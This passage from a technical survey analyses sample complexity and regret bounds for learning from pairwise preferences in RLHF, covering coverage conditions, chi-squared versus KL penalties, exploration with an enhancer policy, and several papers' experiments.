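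If C were as large as e^25, reaching a gap of 0.05 with a million candidates would take about 1.5 × 10^16 comparisons. Ye and colleagues conclude that a developer is unlikely to learn the optimal policy from a dataset collected in advance, so they turn to iterative collection.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the two numbers are indirect evidence for it. Probability ratios give an upper bound on C, and C can be far smaller if the function class generalizes well. Two models may word the same answer differently, which makes the ratio enormous even when the preference between the answers is easy to predict. The Gemma figure also compares two separate models, not a trained policy with its own starting point. The regularized equilibrium raises no response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β), so a ratio of e^25 is possible only when β is 0.04 or less.

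### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy near the data. It grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a policy can make a rare response many times more likely with little penalty. They use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. If a policy raises a response's probability from 0.1% to 50% and scales the others down by the same factor, the KL divergence is about 2.8, but the χ² divergence, in their convention, is about 125.

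With rewards between 0 and 1, a combined χ² and KL penalty limits the increase in a response's probability to a factor on the order of 1/β, rather than exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, that is roughly 10 instead of 22,000.

For general preferences, Huang and colleagues give an iterative method that uses a single dataset. It fits a preference function by least squares, then improves the policy by self-play with the χ² penalty. The resulting policy is close to the von Neumann winner. The sample complexity depends on a *local coverage* condition, which they describe as stronger than covering the equilibrium policy alone but much weaker than unilateral coverage.

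This is consistent with Cui and Du's worst-case result that unilateral coverage is necessary in offline zero-sum games. Under certain weaker conditions, some games can't be solved, but a dataset that lacks unilateral coverage can still be enough for a particular game.

Huang and colleagues tested only the Bradley-Terry version of their method, χPO, on text summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as judge. At β = 0.005, DPO's win rate was 14.7% after one pass through the data and 0.5% after four, while χPO's stayed between 50.6% and 52.8%. At β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference was within the noise (55.8% for DPO and 56.5% for χPO). DPO's collapse is clear evidence that a weak KL penalty can fail on fixed data. It is less clear how much the χ² divergence itself helped, since it is a stronger penalty at the same β, and a larger β would also have restrained DPO.

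### A faster rate without pessimism

With a KL penalty, the learner may not need pessimism. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) fit a preference function by least squares and compute the equilibrium of the fitted game as if it were the true one. Under unilateral coverage, they prove that the duality gap shrinks as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/√n for the pessimistic bound.

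The pessimistic proof splits the gap into five terms and shows that four are at most zero. The fifth is the average amount by which the pessimistic estimate undervalues the equilibrium policy. It is proportional to the estimation error, which falls only as 1/√n. Zhang and colleagues start from the identity that, against a fixed opponent, a policy's penalised score falls short of the best reply's by β times the policy's KL divergence from the best reply. The KL divergence between two such policies is at most half the square of the largest difference between their exponents. A small error in the preferences therefore lowers the score by an amount at most proportional to the square of the error.

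For example, suppose annotators split evenly between two responses, the reference policy gives both equally often, and β = 0.1. If the learner estimates the split as 52 to 48, the resulting policy has a gap of about 0.0005. If it estimates 51 to 49, the gap is a quarter as large.

Computing the exact equilibrium of the fitted game takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues also analyse self-play on it. After T updates, the last policy satisfies the same statistical guarantee up to an added optimization error of order 1/√T. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) extends the 1/n rate to games with several steps, again without pessimism.

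The rate improves, but coverage remains a problem. Zhang and colleagues' coverage coefficient takes the worst case over all rival policies, including one that always gives a single response the reference policy almost never produces. Unless the function class generalizes to such responses, the coefficient can be extremely large for a language model.

### Covering the reference policy

Zhang and colleagues describe their guarantee as, to their knowledge, the first without pessimism for offline KL-regularized games. But Wu and colleagues had already proved one for the preference game in 2025, under a different coverage condition. (The same paper has the corresponding online result.) Their algorithm also solves the fitted game directly, with a maximum-likelihood fit, and they call this *greedy sampling*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy has a gap of at most ε once

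n ≥ (8/β)·(exp(2/β) + (4/β²)·exp(8/β))·C_ref·ln(N/δ)/ε.

C_ref is the largest ratio, over all pairs of responses, of a pair's probability when the reference policy generates both responses to its probability in the data. If the data come from the reference policy, C_ref is essentially 1.

Wu and colleagues call this condition *single-policy coverage*, but it is stronger than that name usually implies. In offline learning, the phrase usually means that the data cover the policy the learner hopes to find, as in the condition that Huang and colleagues proved insufficient. Here the data must cover the reference policy. The equilibrium of any preference function, and the best reply to any opponent, gives each response between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times as often as the reference policy does. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every pair of policies the proof considers, up to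 a factor of exp(2/β). The bound accounts for covering these policies through exponential factors in 1/β instead of through the coverage coefficient.

The factor in front of C_ref·ln(N/δ)/ε is about 95,000 at β = 1 and 1.8 × 10^39 at β = 0.1. The pessimistic bound can also be written in terms of β when the data come from the reference policy. Its proof only requires coverage of the equilibrium policy against one particular best reply, so exp(2/β) can replace C. The table gives the number of comparisons each bound then requires with a million candidates and 95% confidence.

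| β | Target gap ε | Pessimistic, Ye and colleagues | Greedy, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.6 million | 32 million |
| 1 | 0.01 | 40 million | 160 million |
| 1 | 0.001 | 4.0 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.0 × 10^14 | 6.0 × 10^41 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 2.6 × 10^17 | 3.0 × 10^43 |

The greedy bound is smaller only when ε is below about 0.0025 at β = 1, or below 10^−29 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the bound with the slower rate is therefore better for any accuracy that a developer could want. Neither sample size at β = 0.1 is feasible, however, since no one can collect 10^14 comparisons.

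Wu and colleagues say they don't know whether the exponential factors are necessary. Much of exp(8/β) is avoidable. It comes from the step that bounds how far the rival's best reply moves when the true preferences replace the estimated ones. They compare the two replies response by response, which introduces a factor of exp(1/β) several times. An alternative is to change the preferences gradually from the estimate to the truth and add up the resulting changes in the reply. Every reply along the way stays within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy, so exp(2/β) is enough. The leading factor drops to about 74 at β = 1, so a gap of 0.05 would take about 25,000 comparisons. At β = 0.1 it is still about 10^12.

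Some exponential growth is unavoidable, though, as the X, Y, Z game shows. Suppose the reference policy gives Z with probability exp(−0.04/β), splits the rest evenly between X and Y, and generates all the data. A rival that always answers Z incurs a penalty of only 0.04. Until Z appears in the data, the two worlds look identical, so in one of them the learned policy has a gap of at least 0.086 − 0.04, or about 0.046. The number of comparisons needed to see Z grows as exp(0.04/β).

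The exponent is one-fiftieth of the one in exp(2/β), so this argument does not work at β = 0.1. At β = 0.0025, Z appears about once in nine million responses. A dataset of a million comparisons then has an 80% chance of containing no Z, even though it covers the reference policy perfectly.

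## How many rounds and comparisons exploration needs

A learner that can ask for new comparisons can look for responses that a fixed dataset lacks. In the X, Y, Z game, five comparisons of X with Z were enough. *Exploration* means choosing such comparisons when there are too many responses to try them all.

### Bounds without a KL penalty

One early method for general preferences makes two copies of a learning algorithm play against each other. In each round, both copies see the prompt and pick a response, and an annotator compares the two. The winner receives +1 and the loser −1. Dudík and colleagues use copies of Exp4.P, an algorithm that keeps a weight for every candidate policy. The algorithm's total reward is never far below that of the best single policy in hindsight, even if an adversary sets the rewards. Each copy needs this guarantee because its opponent keeps changing.

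One copy's gain is the other's loss, so if neither copy could have done much better with a fixed policy, their average policies must be close to equilibrium. With K possible responses and |Π| candidate policies, the number of comparisons needed is of order

K·ln(|Π|/δ)/ε².

For 100 responses, a million policies, 95% confidence and an equilibrium gap of 0.05 (0.1 on the paper's scale of −1 to 1), this expression is about 168,000 before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

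The other two methods of Dudík and colleagues don't need a weight for every policy. Both pick pairs of responses uniformly at random. Any particular ordered pair then comes up once in K² comparisons on average, so the learner multiplies each result by K² to get an unbiased estimate. This scaling makes the estimates noisier and raises the number of comparisons to order K²·ln(|Π|/δ)/ε², or about 17 million in the example. Both methods also call a classification subroutine repeatedly. The better of their two bounds on the number of calls is polynomial in K and 1/ε, but it is over 10^17 in the example.

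Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, give an algorithm with low regret and manageable computation. It uses a regression subroutine to predict the outcome of each comparison. For a class of N candidate preference functions, its regret is of order √(K·T·ln N). This regret measures the learner against the strongest rival in every round, and it equals twice the sum of equilibrium gaps if the learner's policy is an even mixture of the two it samples from. They must assume realizability, because without it no algorithm can keep this kind of regret from growing in proportion to T. Dudík and colleagues don't need the assumption because they compare the learner only with the best fixed policy from a given set.

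The factor K makes all of these bounds useless for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. A useful bound has to depend on how well comparisons generalize from some responses to others.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, obtain such a bound for tasks with many steps. They construct a game in which two players each act in their own copy of the task, and the payoff is the probability that an annotator prefers the first player's whole sequence of actions to the second's. The equilibrium of this game is the von Neumann winner of the original task, so existing algorithms for multi-agent games can find it.

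If the preference depends only on how each sequence ends, each player can run an algorithm designed for adversarial rewards. With finitely many states and actions, this takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, where ε is the error. For a linear model with infinitely many states, the players' algorithm has regret that grows as the 6/7 power of the number of rounds, so it needs on the order of 1/ε⁷ comparisons, and halving the error requires 128 times as many.

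For preferences over whole sequences, their bound has one term for learning how the environment responds to actions and another for learning the preferences. Text generation doesn't need the first term, because each new token is simply added to the text. The remaining bound is of order d·ln N/ε², where d is the *eluder dimension* of the preference class, the length of the longest series of comparisons in which each comparison can still distinguish two members of the class that nearly agree on all the earlier ones.

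| Method | Order of comparisons for gap ε | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Dudík and colleagues, two copies | K·ln(\|Π\|/δ)/ε² | A stored weight for every policy |
| Dudík and colleagues, random pairs | K²·ln(\|Π\|/δ)/ε² | A classification subroutine |
| Saha and Krishnamurthy | K·ln N/ε² | Realizability and a regression subroutine |
| Wang and colleagues, known environment | d·ln N/ε² | Realizability and a search over all plausible models |

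### Why 1/ε² is unavoidable without a penalty

Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, study games in which the learner sees only noisy payoffs. They state that, for the worst such game, every method needs at least on the order of 1/ε² samples to find an ε-equilibrium. Sampling every entry of the payoff table equally often and solving the estimated game matches this dependence on ε.

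A faster rate of order 1/ε has been proved for some games, but for the easier task of finding two policies whose payoff against each other is within ε of the game's value. In a preference game this task requires no data, because any policy played against itself wins exactly half the time, which is the game's value.

Their lower bound covers zero-sum games in general, but two responses are enough to show the same rate for preference games. Suppose A beats B either 65% or 35% of the time. To keep the gap within 0.05, the learner has to give A at least two thirds of the time in the first case and at most one third in the second. So it must find out which case holds, and this takes about 30 comparisons at 95% confidence. For a gap of 0.01, the same argument with 53% and 47% takes about 750. Cycles play no part in this, since Bradley-Terry can represent any preference between two responses. (With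 a KL penalty, some algorithms achieve regret that grows only logarithmically.)

Some games with many responses are also easier than the worst case. In *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023) study games with a *pure* equilibrium, where each player always makes the same choice. The number of samples their algorithm needs is close to a lower bound that depends only on the payoffs in the equilibrium's row and column. If one response beats all the others, those payoffs are for the same pairs of responses that unilateral coverage requires, but the learner doesn't have to know in advance which response wins.

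### The eluder coefficient

Ye and colleagues measure generalization with the *eluder coefficient*, which adds up how much each round could still surprise a learner who has fitted all the earlier ones. Let P̂ be the preference function fitted before round t, and let policies π and π′ supply the two responses for the next comparison. The *information ratio* is

Γ_t(π, π′) = max over candidates P of |P(π beats π′) − P̂(π beats π′)| / √(λ + S_t(P)).

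S_t(P) adds up, over the earlier rounds, the average squared difference between P and P̂ on the pairs compared in each round. The small constant λ keeps the denominator above zero. The ratio is large when some candidate agrees with the fit on all earlier comparisons but disagrees about the next one. The eluder coefficient d is the largest possible value, over all sequences of policy pairs, of

min(1, Γ_1²) + min(1, Γ_2²) + … + min(1, Γ_T²).

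A linear model shows how this sum behaves. Suppose P(a beats b) = 1/2 + θᵀψ(a, b), where ψ(a, b) is a vector of D features of the pair with norm at most 1, and θ is an unknown weight vector. Suppose also that any two candidate values of θ are at most 1 apart.

With one feature, the squared ratio is ψ² divided by the sum of λ and all earlier values of ψ². If ψ is 1 in every round and λ is tiny, the terms are about 1, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and they add up to about 4.5 over twenty rounds.

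The coefficient assumes the least favourable order, however. The early comparisons may have very small values of ψ, each just large enough to double the denominator, so that each one counts as a full surprise. With λ = 0.0003, this can happen twelve times before ψ reaches its maximum. In D dimensions, the same doubling argument gives

d ≤ D·log₂(1 + T/(Dλ)).

So d grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

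Ye and colleagues derive a similar expression for the Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards. It has an extra factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because comparisons provide little information about a reward difference when one response almost always wins. They don't estimate d for a neural network.

### The main agent and the enhancer

The algorithm of Ye and colleagues trains two policies. The *main agent* is the policy the developer wants, and the *enhancer* exists to make the comparisons informative. Each of the T rounds has four steps:

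1. Fit a preference function P̂ to all earlier comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Compute the regularized Nash equilibrium of P̂ and use it as the main agent.
3. Choose as the enhancer the policy whose comparison with the main agent is most uncertain, meaning that it has the largest information ratio, calculated on the data collected so far.
4. Draw m prompts, take one response to each from the main agent and one from the enhancer, and obtain a comparison for each pair.

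After the last round, the learner picks the best main agent with a validation set.

In the X, Y, Z game, suppose World 2 is the true one, the earlier data contain only X and Y, and β is small enough to ignore. If the learner fits World 1, the main agent always answers X. The two worlds differ most on X against Z, since X wins 70% of the time in World 1 and never in World 2. The enhancer therefore answers Z. A batch of comparisons in which X always loses to Z rules out World 1, and the next main agent answers Y.

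The main policy's objective here doesn't account for uncertainty, and the developer can train the policy with the usual methods for a known preference model. Many other exploration methods add an uncertainty bonus to the main policy's objective so that the policy itself generates unfamiliar responses.

### Why some round must be good

Consider the main agent's strongest rival under the true preferences. The main agent is the exact equilibrium of the fitted game, so no rival can beat it there. If the rival does beat it in reality, P̂ must have predicted the wrong win rate between the two. The KL penalties are the same in both games and cancel out, which gives

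gap(main agent) ≤ P̂(main agent beats rival) − P(main agent beats rival).

The right side is a prediction error, which is at most the information ratio for the main agent and the rival times a factor that bounds how badly P̂ can fit the data already collected. The rival is unknown, but the enhancer has the largest information ratio of any policy paired with the main agent. The uncertainty about the main agent against the rival is therefore no greater than the uncertainty about the main agent against the enhancer.

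The squared ratios, each capped at 1, add up to at most d. If T is at least 2d, their average is at most 1/2, so at least one round has a squared ratio of 1/2 or less. If the batches are also large enough, the fitting error is small and that round's main agent is close to equilibrium.

### The theorem and its numbers

Let N be the number of candidate preference functions, and let T be the first whole number that is at least twice the eluder coefficient for T rounds. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the T main agents has an equilibrium gap of at most ε if each round uses

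m = 18·T·ln(2TN/δ)/ε²

comparisons. The total is T times this, or 18·T²·ln(2TN/δ)/ε². Since T is about 2d, the algorithm needs about 2d rounds and on the order of d²/ε² comparisons, times a logarithm. The constant λ works out to ε²/9, so a smaller ε raises d slightly.

With T = 20, a million candidates and δ = ε = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(8 × 10^8) ≈ 20.5. Each round then needs

18 × 20 × 20.5 / 0.0025 ≈ 2.95 million comparisons,

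and the whole run needs about 59 million. The table varies the inputs. Its last row uses the value of T that the linear bound gives for ten features, again with a million candidates.

| Rounds T | Target ε | Comparisons per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.74 million | 15 million |
| 20 | 0.05 | 3.0 million | 59 million |
| 20 | 0.01 | 74 million | 1.5 billion |
| 338 | 0.05 | 57 million | 19 billion |

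Twenty rounds is optimistic. At ε = 0.05, the linear bound gives 34 rounds for a single feature, and the doubling sequence shows that the theorem's condition requires T to be at least 31.

The offline bound for the same million candidates was about 215,000 comparisons times the coverage coefficient C. The online total of 59 million is smaller once C exceeds about 270, which is far below the e^25 considered earlier for language models. Exploration replaces C, which depends on the unknown equilibrium, with a quantity that depends only on the function class.

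These totals are sufficient, but a real run may need far fewer comparisons. The theorem has to cover both the least favourable preferences and the sequence of rounds that postpones surprises the longest. For the A, B, C cycle with 100 possible values per win rate, it would require more than a billion comparisons for a gap of 0.05, while estimating the three win rates directly takes 2,874. Only a lower bound could show that a smaller number, such as half the total, is too few. The two-response example gives a lower bound of about 30 comparisons for the game without a penalty.

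Part of the excess arises because the proof bounds the fitting error of each round separately and adds up the T bounds, even though the learner fits one function to all the data together. Standard tools for data collected in sequence should bound the total error with a single logarithm. The batch size would then lose its factor of T, and the total number of comparisons would be of order d·ln N/ε², as in the bound of Wang and colleagues. With the other constants unchanged, the example would need about 3 million comparisons. The algorithm would keep its practical advantage of updating the policy 20 times instead of after every comparison.

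### What the theorem assumes

Exploration doesn't make up for a function class that leaves out the true preferences. The enhancer explores where the candidates disagree, so it can't detect an error that they all share. If the class contains only Bradley-Terry functions and the true preferences are cyclic, the candidates that fit the data best may all make the same wrong prediction. In that case the information ratio is low, but the main agent can still lose badly to some rival.

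The second step of each round calls the minimax oracle, which uses no comparisons but can take a lot of computation. If Nash-MD replaced the oracle, its bound of about 80,000 updates per game at β = 0.1 would add up to 1.6 million updates over 20 rounds. The solution can be approximate. If a rival can beat the main agent by at most 0.02 in the fitted game, the proof still holds with 0.02 added to the final gap. However, even this weaker condition is hard to verify for a language model.

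The search for the enhancer is harder to justify because it requires maximizing over all policies and, for each policy, over all candidate preference functions. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this uncertainty has no closed form for general neural networks and that developers have to use heuristics in practice. The proof tolerates an imperfect search. If the enhancer always reaches at least half of the largest possible information ratio, the guaranteed gap doubles, and returning it to its original size takes four times as many comparisons. But a heuristic doesn't guarantee any such fraction, and the proof fails if the heuristic misses the relevant responses altogether.

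The guarantee also covers only some round, not necessarily the last, and choosing that round with a validation set takes the additional comparisons discussed earlier. In principle, the learner could avoid these comparisons by keeping the main agent from the round with the smallest information ratio, which it has already calculated to choose the enhancer. This would work because the proof bounds the gap of every main agent by a multiple of that ratio, but it again depends on being able to calculate the ratio.

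The theorem doesn't guarantee that the enhancer itself is a good policy. In a second version of the algorithm, Ye and colleagues restrict the enhancer to policies close to the main agent and shrink the allowed distance as the uncertainty falls. They prove that the enhancer then also approaches equilibrium, but only to within a gap of order √ε, and only if there is a limit on how far any response's log-probability can move from its value under the reference policy. At ε = 0.05 the gap is about 0.22 before constants, so the main agent remains the policy to deploy.

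### The 2024 experiment

Ye and colleagues tested a practical version on Zephyr-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, with 60,000 training prompts. Instead of human annotators, they used a preference model based on LLaMA3-8B, which they had trained on about 700,000 comparisons from public datasets. In each of three rounds, they retrained a second preference model on all the comparisons so far, then trained the policy afresh from the starting model with self-play IPO, which approximates the minimax oracle.

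The table gives each model's win rate against offline IPO on 3,000 test prompts, as judged by the LLaMA3-based preference model. It also gives each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares the model's answers with its own.

| Model | Win rate against offline IPO | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.121 | 4.63 |
| Offline DPO | 0.41 | 9.33 |
| Offline IPO | 0.50 | 9.36 |
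| Online, three rounds | 0.78 | 17.67 |

The same model labelled the training data and judged the outputs for the 0.78 figure, so the figure measures how well the policy learned that model's preferences. This is a reasonable test in a simulation, where the labelling model represents the true preferences. The online model also scores nearly twice as high as offline IPO on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge and different prompts, so the gain isn't limited to evaluations by the labelling model.

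The experiment departs most from the algorithm in the enhancer. For each prompt, it drew four responses from the main agent and used the winner of a small tournament among them as the enhancer's response. This favours responses that win, whereas the theory favours responses whose outcome is uncertain. Picking the best of four also limits exploration, because it raises any response's probability by at most a factor of four. A response that the main agent gives once in a million times would appear at most four times in a million. In the X, Y, Z game, if the main agent never answered Z, the enhancer would never answer Z either, and the learner would stay in the wrong world indefinitely.

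The self-play step also differs from the theory, which uses the log-probability of the whole response. Ye and colleagues found that IPO would not normally converge with this, so they averaged the log-probability over the response's length.

The experiment is good evidence that collecting comparisons in rounds can beat training once on a fixed dataset, but it doesn't test the theorem. It doesn't measure the equilibrium gap, because it compares the final policy only with a few fixed opponents, not with the strongest possible opponent. If we ignore the KL penalty, a win rate of 0.78 against offline IPO shows that offline IPO has a gap of at least 0.28, but it gives no upper bound on the online policy's gap.

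The sample size is also far from the theorem's range. If each of the three rounds used all 60,000 prompts and three comparisons per tournament, the run would involve 540,000 comparisons, about 1% of the total in the worked example. Nobody knows whether three rounds is close to 2d for this preference model. The experiment also doesn't vary the number of rounds or the batch size, so it can't show how the error falls as either increases.

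The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of exploration. The offline methods learned from two responses per prompt from a fixed dataset, while the online method drew four at a time and also had newer responses. Running the online method with two ordinary samples from the current policy and the same number of comparisons would show how much the best-of-four enhancer adds.

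## Why a KL penalty allows faster learning, and what it costs

Without a KL penalty, every algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/ε² comparisons in the worst case, which corresponds to regret of order √T. With a penalty, several algorithms have regret of order log T, so the number of comparisons grows only as 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. Learning is faster because an error in the estimated preferences reduces a penalised policy's performance by roughly the square of the error, while an unpenalised policy's performance can fall in proportion to the error.

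### An error and its square

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Annotators slightly prefer B, so A beats B with probability 1/2 − e/2, but the learner estimates this probability as 1/2 + e/2. This error of e makes the learner wrongly conclude that annotators prefer A.

Without a penalty, the learner always answers A and has an equilibrium gap of e/2. With a penalty, it gives A with probability σ(e/(2β)), only a little more than half if e is small compared with β. Its gap works out to

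(e/2) · tanh(e/(4β)).

The function tanh(z) is close to z when z is small and close to 1 when z is large. The gap is therefore about e²/(8β) when the error is well below β, and about e/2 when the error is well above β.

| Error e | No penalty | β = 0.0025 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0038 | 0.0012 | 0.00012 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.000012 | 0.0000012 |

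In the last column, reducing the error tenfold reduces the gap a hundredfold. At β = 0.0025, the penalty makes no visible difference until the error falls to about 0.01.

After n comparisons of one pair, the typical error is 1/(2√n). If the gap in round n is of order 1/√n, the gaps over T rounds add up to order √T, but if it is of order 1/n, they add up to order ln T.

### The argument for a whole preference game

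The best reply in this example doesn't depend on what the opponent does, but in a cyclic game it does, and the opponent adapts to the learner's mistakes. Lee and colleagues prove that the error still enters as a square in that case. Their theorem is for the bilinear preference model, but the main steps work for any general preference model and are easiest to follow for a single prompt.

Let π̂ be the equilibrium of the fitted game, and let π̃ be its strongest rival under the true preferences. As in the analysis of the enhancer, the fitted game promises π̂ a score of at least one half against everyone, so its true gap is at most a prediction error:

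gap ≤ P̂(π̂ beats π̃) − P(π̂ beats π̃).

The next step uses the condition that P(a beats b) and P(b beats a) sum to one, which in the bilinear model follows from skew-symmetry. Any policy wins exactly half the time against itself, under the fitted preferences and under the true ones. The prediction error is therefore zero if π̃ equals π̂, and it can be large only if the two policies are far apart. Let M be the largest error in the predicted win rate of π̂ against any single response, and let v be the sum over responses of |π̃(a) − π̂(a)|. Then

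gap ≤ M·v.

Without a penalty, v can be as large as 2, so the gap can be as large as 2M, which is linear in the error.

The penalty limits v because it is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola. The rival's penalised score then has a single peak at π̃ and drops by at least βv²/2 at distance v from it. Copying π̂ is one of the rival's options, and it scores one half, which is lower than the peak by exactly the gap. So the gap is at least βv²/2, or equivalently v ≤ √(2·gap/β). Substituting this into the previous bound gives

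gap ≤ M·√(2·gap/β), and therefore gap ≤ 2M²/β.

The gap appears on both sides because the strongest rival to a nearly correct policy is close to that policy, and the prediction error against a close rival is small.

The constant can be four times smaller. The first step leaves out the amount by which π̂'s value against π̃ in the fitted game exceeds one half, which is also at least βv²/2. Including it gives gap ≤ M·v − βv²/2, and the right-hand side is at most M²/(2β) for any v. In the two-response example, M is about e/2, so the bound is about e²/(8β), which matches the exact gap for small errors.

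For the bilinear model with a logistic function, Lee and colleagues state the result as

gap ≤ (1/(8β) + 1/4) · (average of ‖Eφ(a)‖² over responses a from π̂).

E is the difference between the true and estimated weight matrices, and φ(a) is the feature vector of response a. Another proven bound, which does not contain β, is linear in the error when the error is small. It is the better of the two bounds when the penalty is weak.

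Earlier proofs relied on the explicit formula for the KL-penalised best reply, which contains an exponential of win rates divided by β. This proof uses only the penalty's curvature, so it also covers other strongly convex penalties. Lee and colleagues list the χ² divergence, entropy and sums of KL divergences from several reference models as examples.

### Greedy sampling

The squared-error bound doesn't specify how to make M small. M is an error against any response, including one that has never appeared in a comparison. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they collect data on such responses.

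Wu and colleagues use the simplest approach, the online version of greedy sampling. In each round, the learner

1. draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy,
2. obtains a comparison of the two,
3. refits the preference function to all comparisons by maximum likelihood, and
4. takes the exact equilibrium of the fitted game as its next policy.

It has no enhancer and adds no bonus for uncertainty.

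This can work because, as with offline data, the penalty keeps every best reply within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy. If a best reply gives some response with probability 0.1, the reference policy gives it with probability at least 0.1·exp(−1/β). Sampling from the reference policy therefore produces that response at least once every 10·exp(1/β) rounds on average, which is about 27 rounds at β = 1 and about 220,000 at β = 0.1.

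With N candidate preference functions and eluder coefficient d, their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order

exp(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ).

Wu and colleagues describe this as the first logarithmic regret bound for RLHF with general preferences. But the constant in their proof is much larger than a reader would expect from the theorem. It grows like exp(9/β)/β³ as β shrinks, and is already about 130,000 at β = 1.

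Most of this excess is avoidable, as it was in their offline theorem. The gap of π̂ equals β times its KL divergence from π̃. Both policies have the form π_ref(a)·exp(…/β), and their exponents differ only by the prediction errors divided by β. The divergence is then half the variance of that difference under some policy between the two, which gives no response more than exp(1/β) times as often as the reference policy. Hence

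gap ≤ (exp(1/β)/(2β)) · (average squared prediction error for π̂ against the reference policy).

The average on the right is over the same kind of pair that greedy sampling collects. With the rest of their proof unchanged, the regret is at most (exp(1/β)/β)·d·ln(NT/δ). The factor multiplying d·ln(NT/δ) falls from 130,000 to 2.7 at β = 1, and from 2 × 10^43 to 220,000 at β = 0.1.

As in the offline setting, better proofs can't remove the exponential altogether, because the learner may have to wait for a rare response. Suppose the reference policy nearly always answers X and gives a rare response, Z, with probability exp(−0.25/β). The function class has two candidates, one in which Z always beats X and one in which Z always loses. Comparisons of X with itself fit both equally well, so the learner may settle on the second when the first is true. Its policy then gives Z even less often than the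 reference policy does, and it discovers the mistake only when the reference policy happens to produce Z.

Until then the gap is about 0.25, since a rival that always answers Z wins nearly every time but incurs a penalty of 0.25. The average wait is exp(0.25/β) rounds, which is about 12 at β = 0.1 and 72 billion at β = 0.01. A learner that selected X and Z for comparison would need only one round.

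### The simulation at β = 1

Wu and colleagues tested greedy sampling on a synthetic problem with six possible responses. Each prompt and response was a list of five random numbers between 0 and 1, and a random 5 × 5 × 5 array of weights determined the win rates. They averaged five runs at β = 1. They also tested versions that choose the second response by a tournament among one or three draws from the current policy. The regret curves had similar shapes, but greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret.

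The experiment supports the claim that regret grows slowly with T, but it can't reveal the exponential factor, exp(1/β). This factor is only 2.7 at β = 1, and it is 7.4 and 20 at β = 1/2 and β = 1/3, which were also tested with greedy sampling. A smaller β would hardly have helped, because there are only six responses to discover. If the reference policy is uniform, it produces all six within about 15 rounds on average.

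The preferences are also very mild. By a rough calculation from the distributions used, a typical win rate is within two percentage points of 50%. At β = 1, a policy that stayed at a uniform reference would have a gap of only about 0.0001.

The comparison with exploration methods is also weak. A tournament with one entrant is a second draw from the current policy, and a tournament with three can make a response at most three times as likely as under that policy. Wu and colleagues note that Ye and colleagues' enhancer was too hard to compute, so neither baseline targets the uncertain comparisons that the theory requires.

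The mild setting also made the equilibrium easy to compute. Repeatedly replacing the policy with its penalised best reply converged to the equilibrium in the experiments. In the A, B, C cycle at β = 0.01, the same procedure would swing further and further from the equilibrium.

### Assuming diverse features

One way to avoid exp(1/β) is to assume that informative responses are easy to obtain. Lee and colleagues assume that the learner has an exploration policy whose responses cover every direction of the D-dimensional feature space. Specifically, the squared component of the feature vector along any direction averages at least C_min. Because the feature vector has length at most 1, C_min is at most 1/D.

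Their version of greedy sampling draws the second response from the exploration policy instead of the reference policy. Leaving out a factor that grows as preferences approach certainty, the regret is at most of order

min{ (1/β)·D⁴·(log T)²/C_min , D²·√T·log T/√C_min }.

The fast bound grows only linearly in 1/β. The other bound doesn't involve β, so the guarantee doesn't break down as the penalty approaches zero, unlike the one from Wu and colleagues.

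With s = D²·log T/√C_min, the fast bound is s²/β and the ordinary bound is s√T. They are equal when √T = s/β, which is when the average gap, s/√T, equals β. Constants aside, the fast rate improves on the ordinary one only after the average gap has fallen below β. The same threshold appeared in the two-response example, where the squared term applied once the error was small compared with β.

In support of the assumption, Lee and colleagues point out that developers already get varied responses by sampling from several models or at several temperatures. They also show that a learner can find a suitable exploration policy with overhead that doesn't grow with T, provided the prompts are varied enough. But varied wording doesn't guarantee variety in every feature direction, and the bound also grows steeply with the dimension. With 4,096 features, D⁴/C_min is at least 10^18.

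Their second algorithm reduces this drawback when the weight matrix has low rank. In *explore-then-commit*, the learner draws both responses from the exploration policy for the first T₀ rounds, fits a low-rank matrix, solves the game once, and keeps that policy. For other problems, this strategy usually has regret of order T^(2/3). Exploration adds up to T₀ to the regret, and an error of order 1/√T₀ in each later round adds about T/√T₀, so the total is smallest when T₀ is of order T^(2/3). With a KL penalty, the later rounds add only about T/(βT₀), and choosing T₀ of order √(T/β) gives regret of the same order.

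For a matrix of rank 2r, the full bound is of order √(rT/β)/C_min², up to logarithmic factors. It contains no explicit power of D, but 1/C_min² is at least D², or about 17 million for 4,096 features.

Bounds that use the eluder coefficient can't take advantage of low rank in this way. Lee and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of a linear version of the bilinear model is at least of order D², even for matrices of rank 2. Low rank makes the set of candidate functions much smaller, but an unfavourable sequence of comparisons can still isolate one pair of features at a time, and the result for each of the D(D − 1)/2 pairs can be a surprise.

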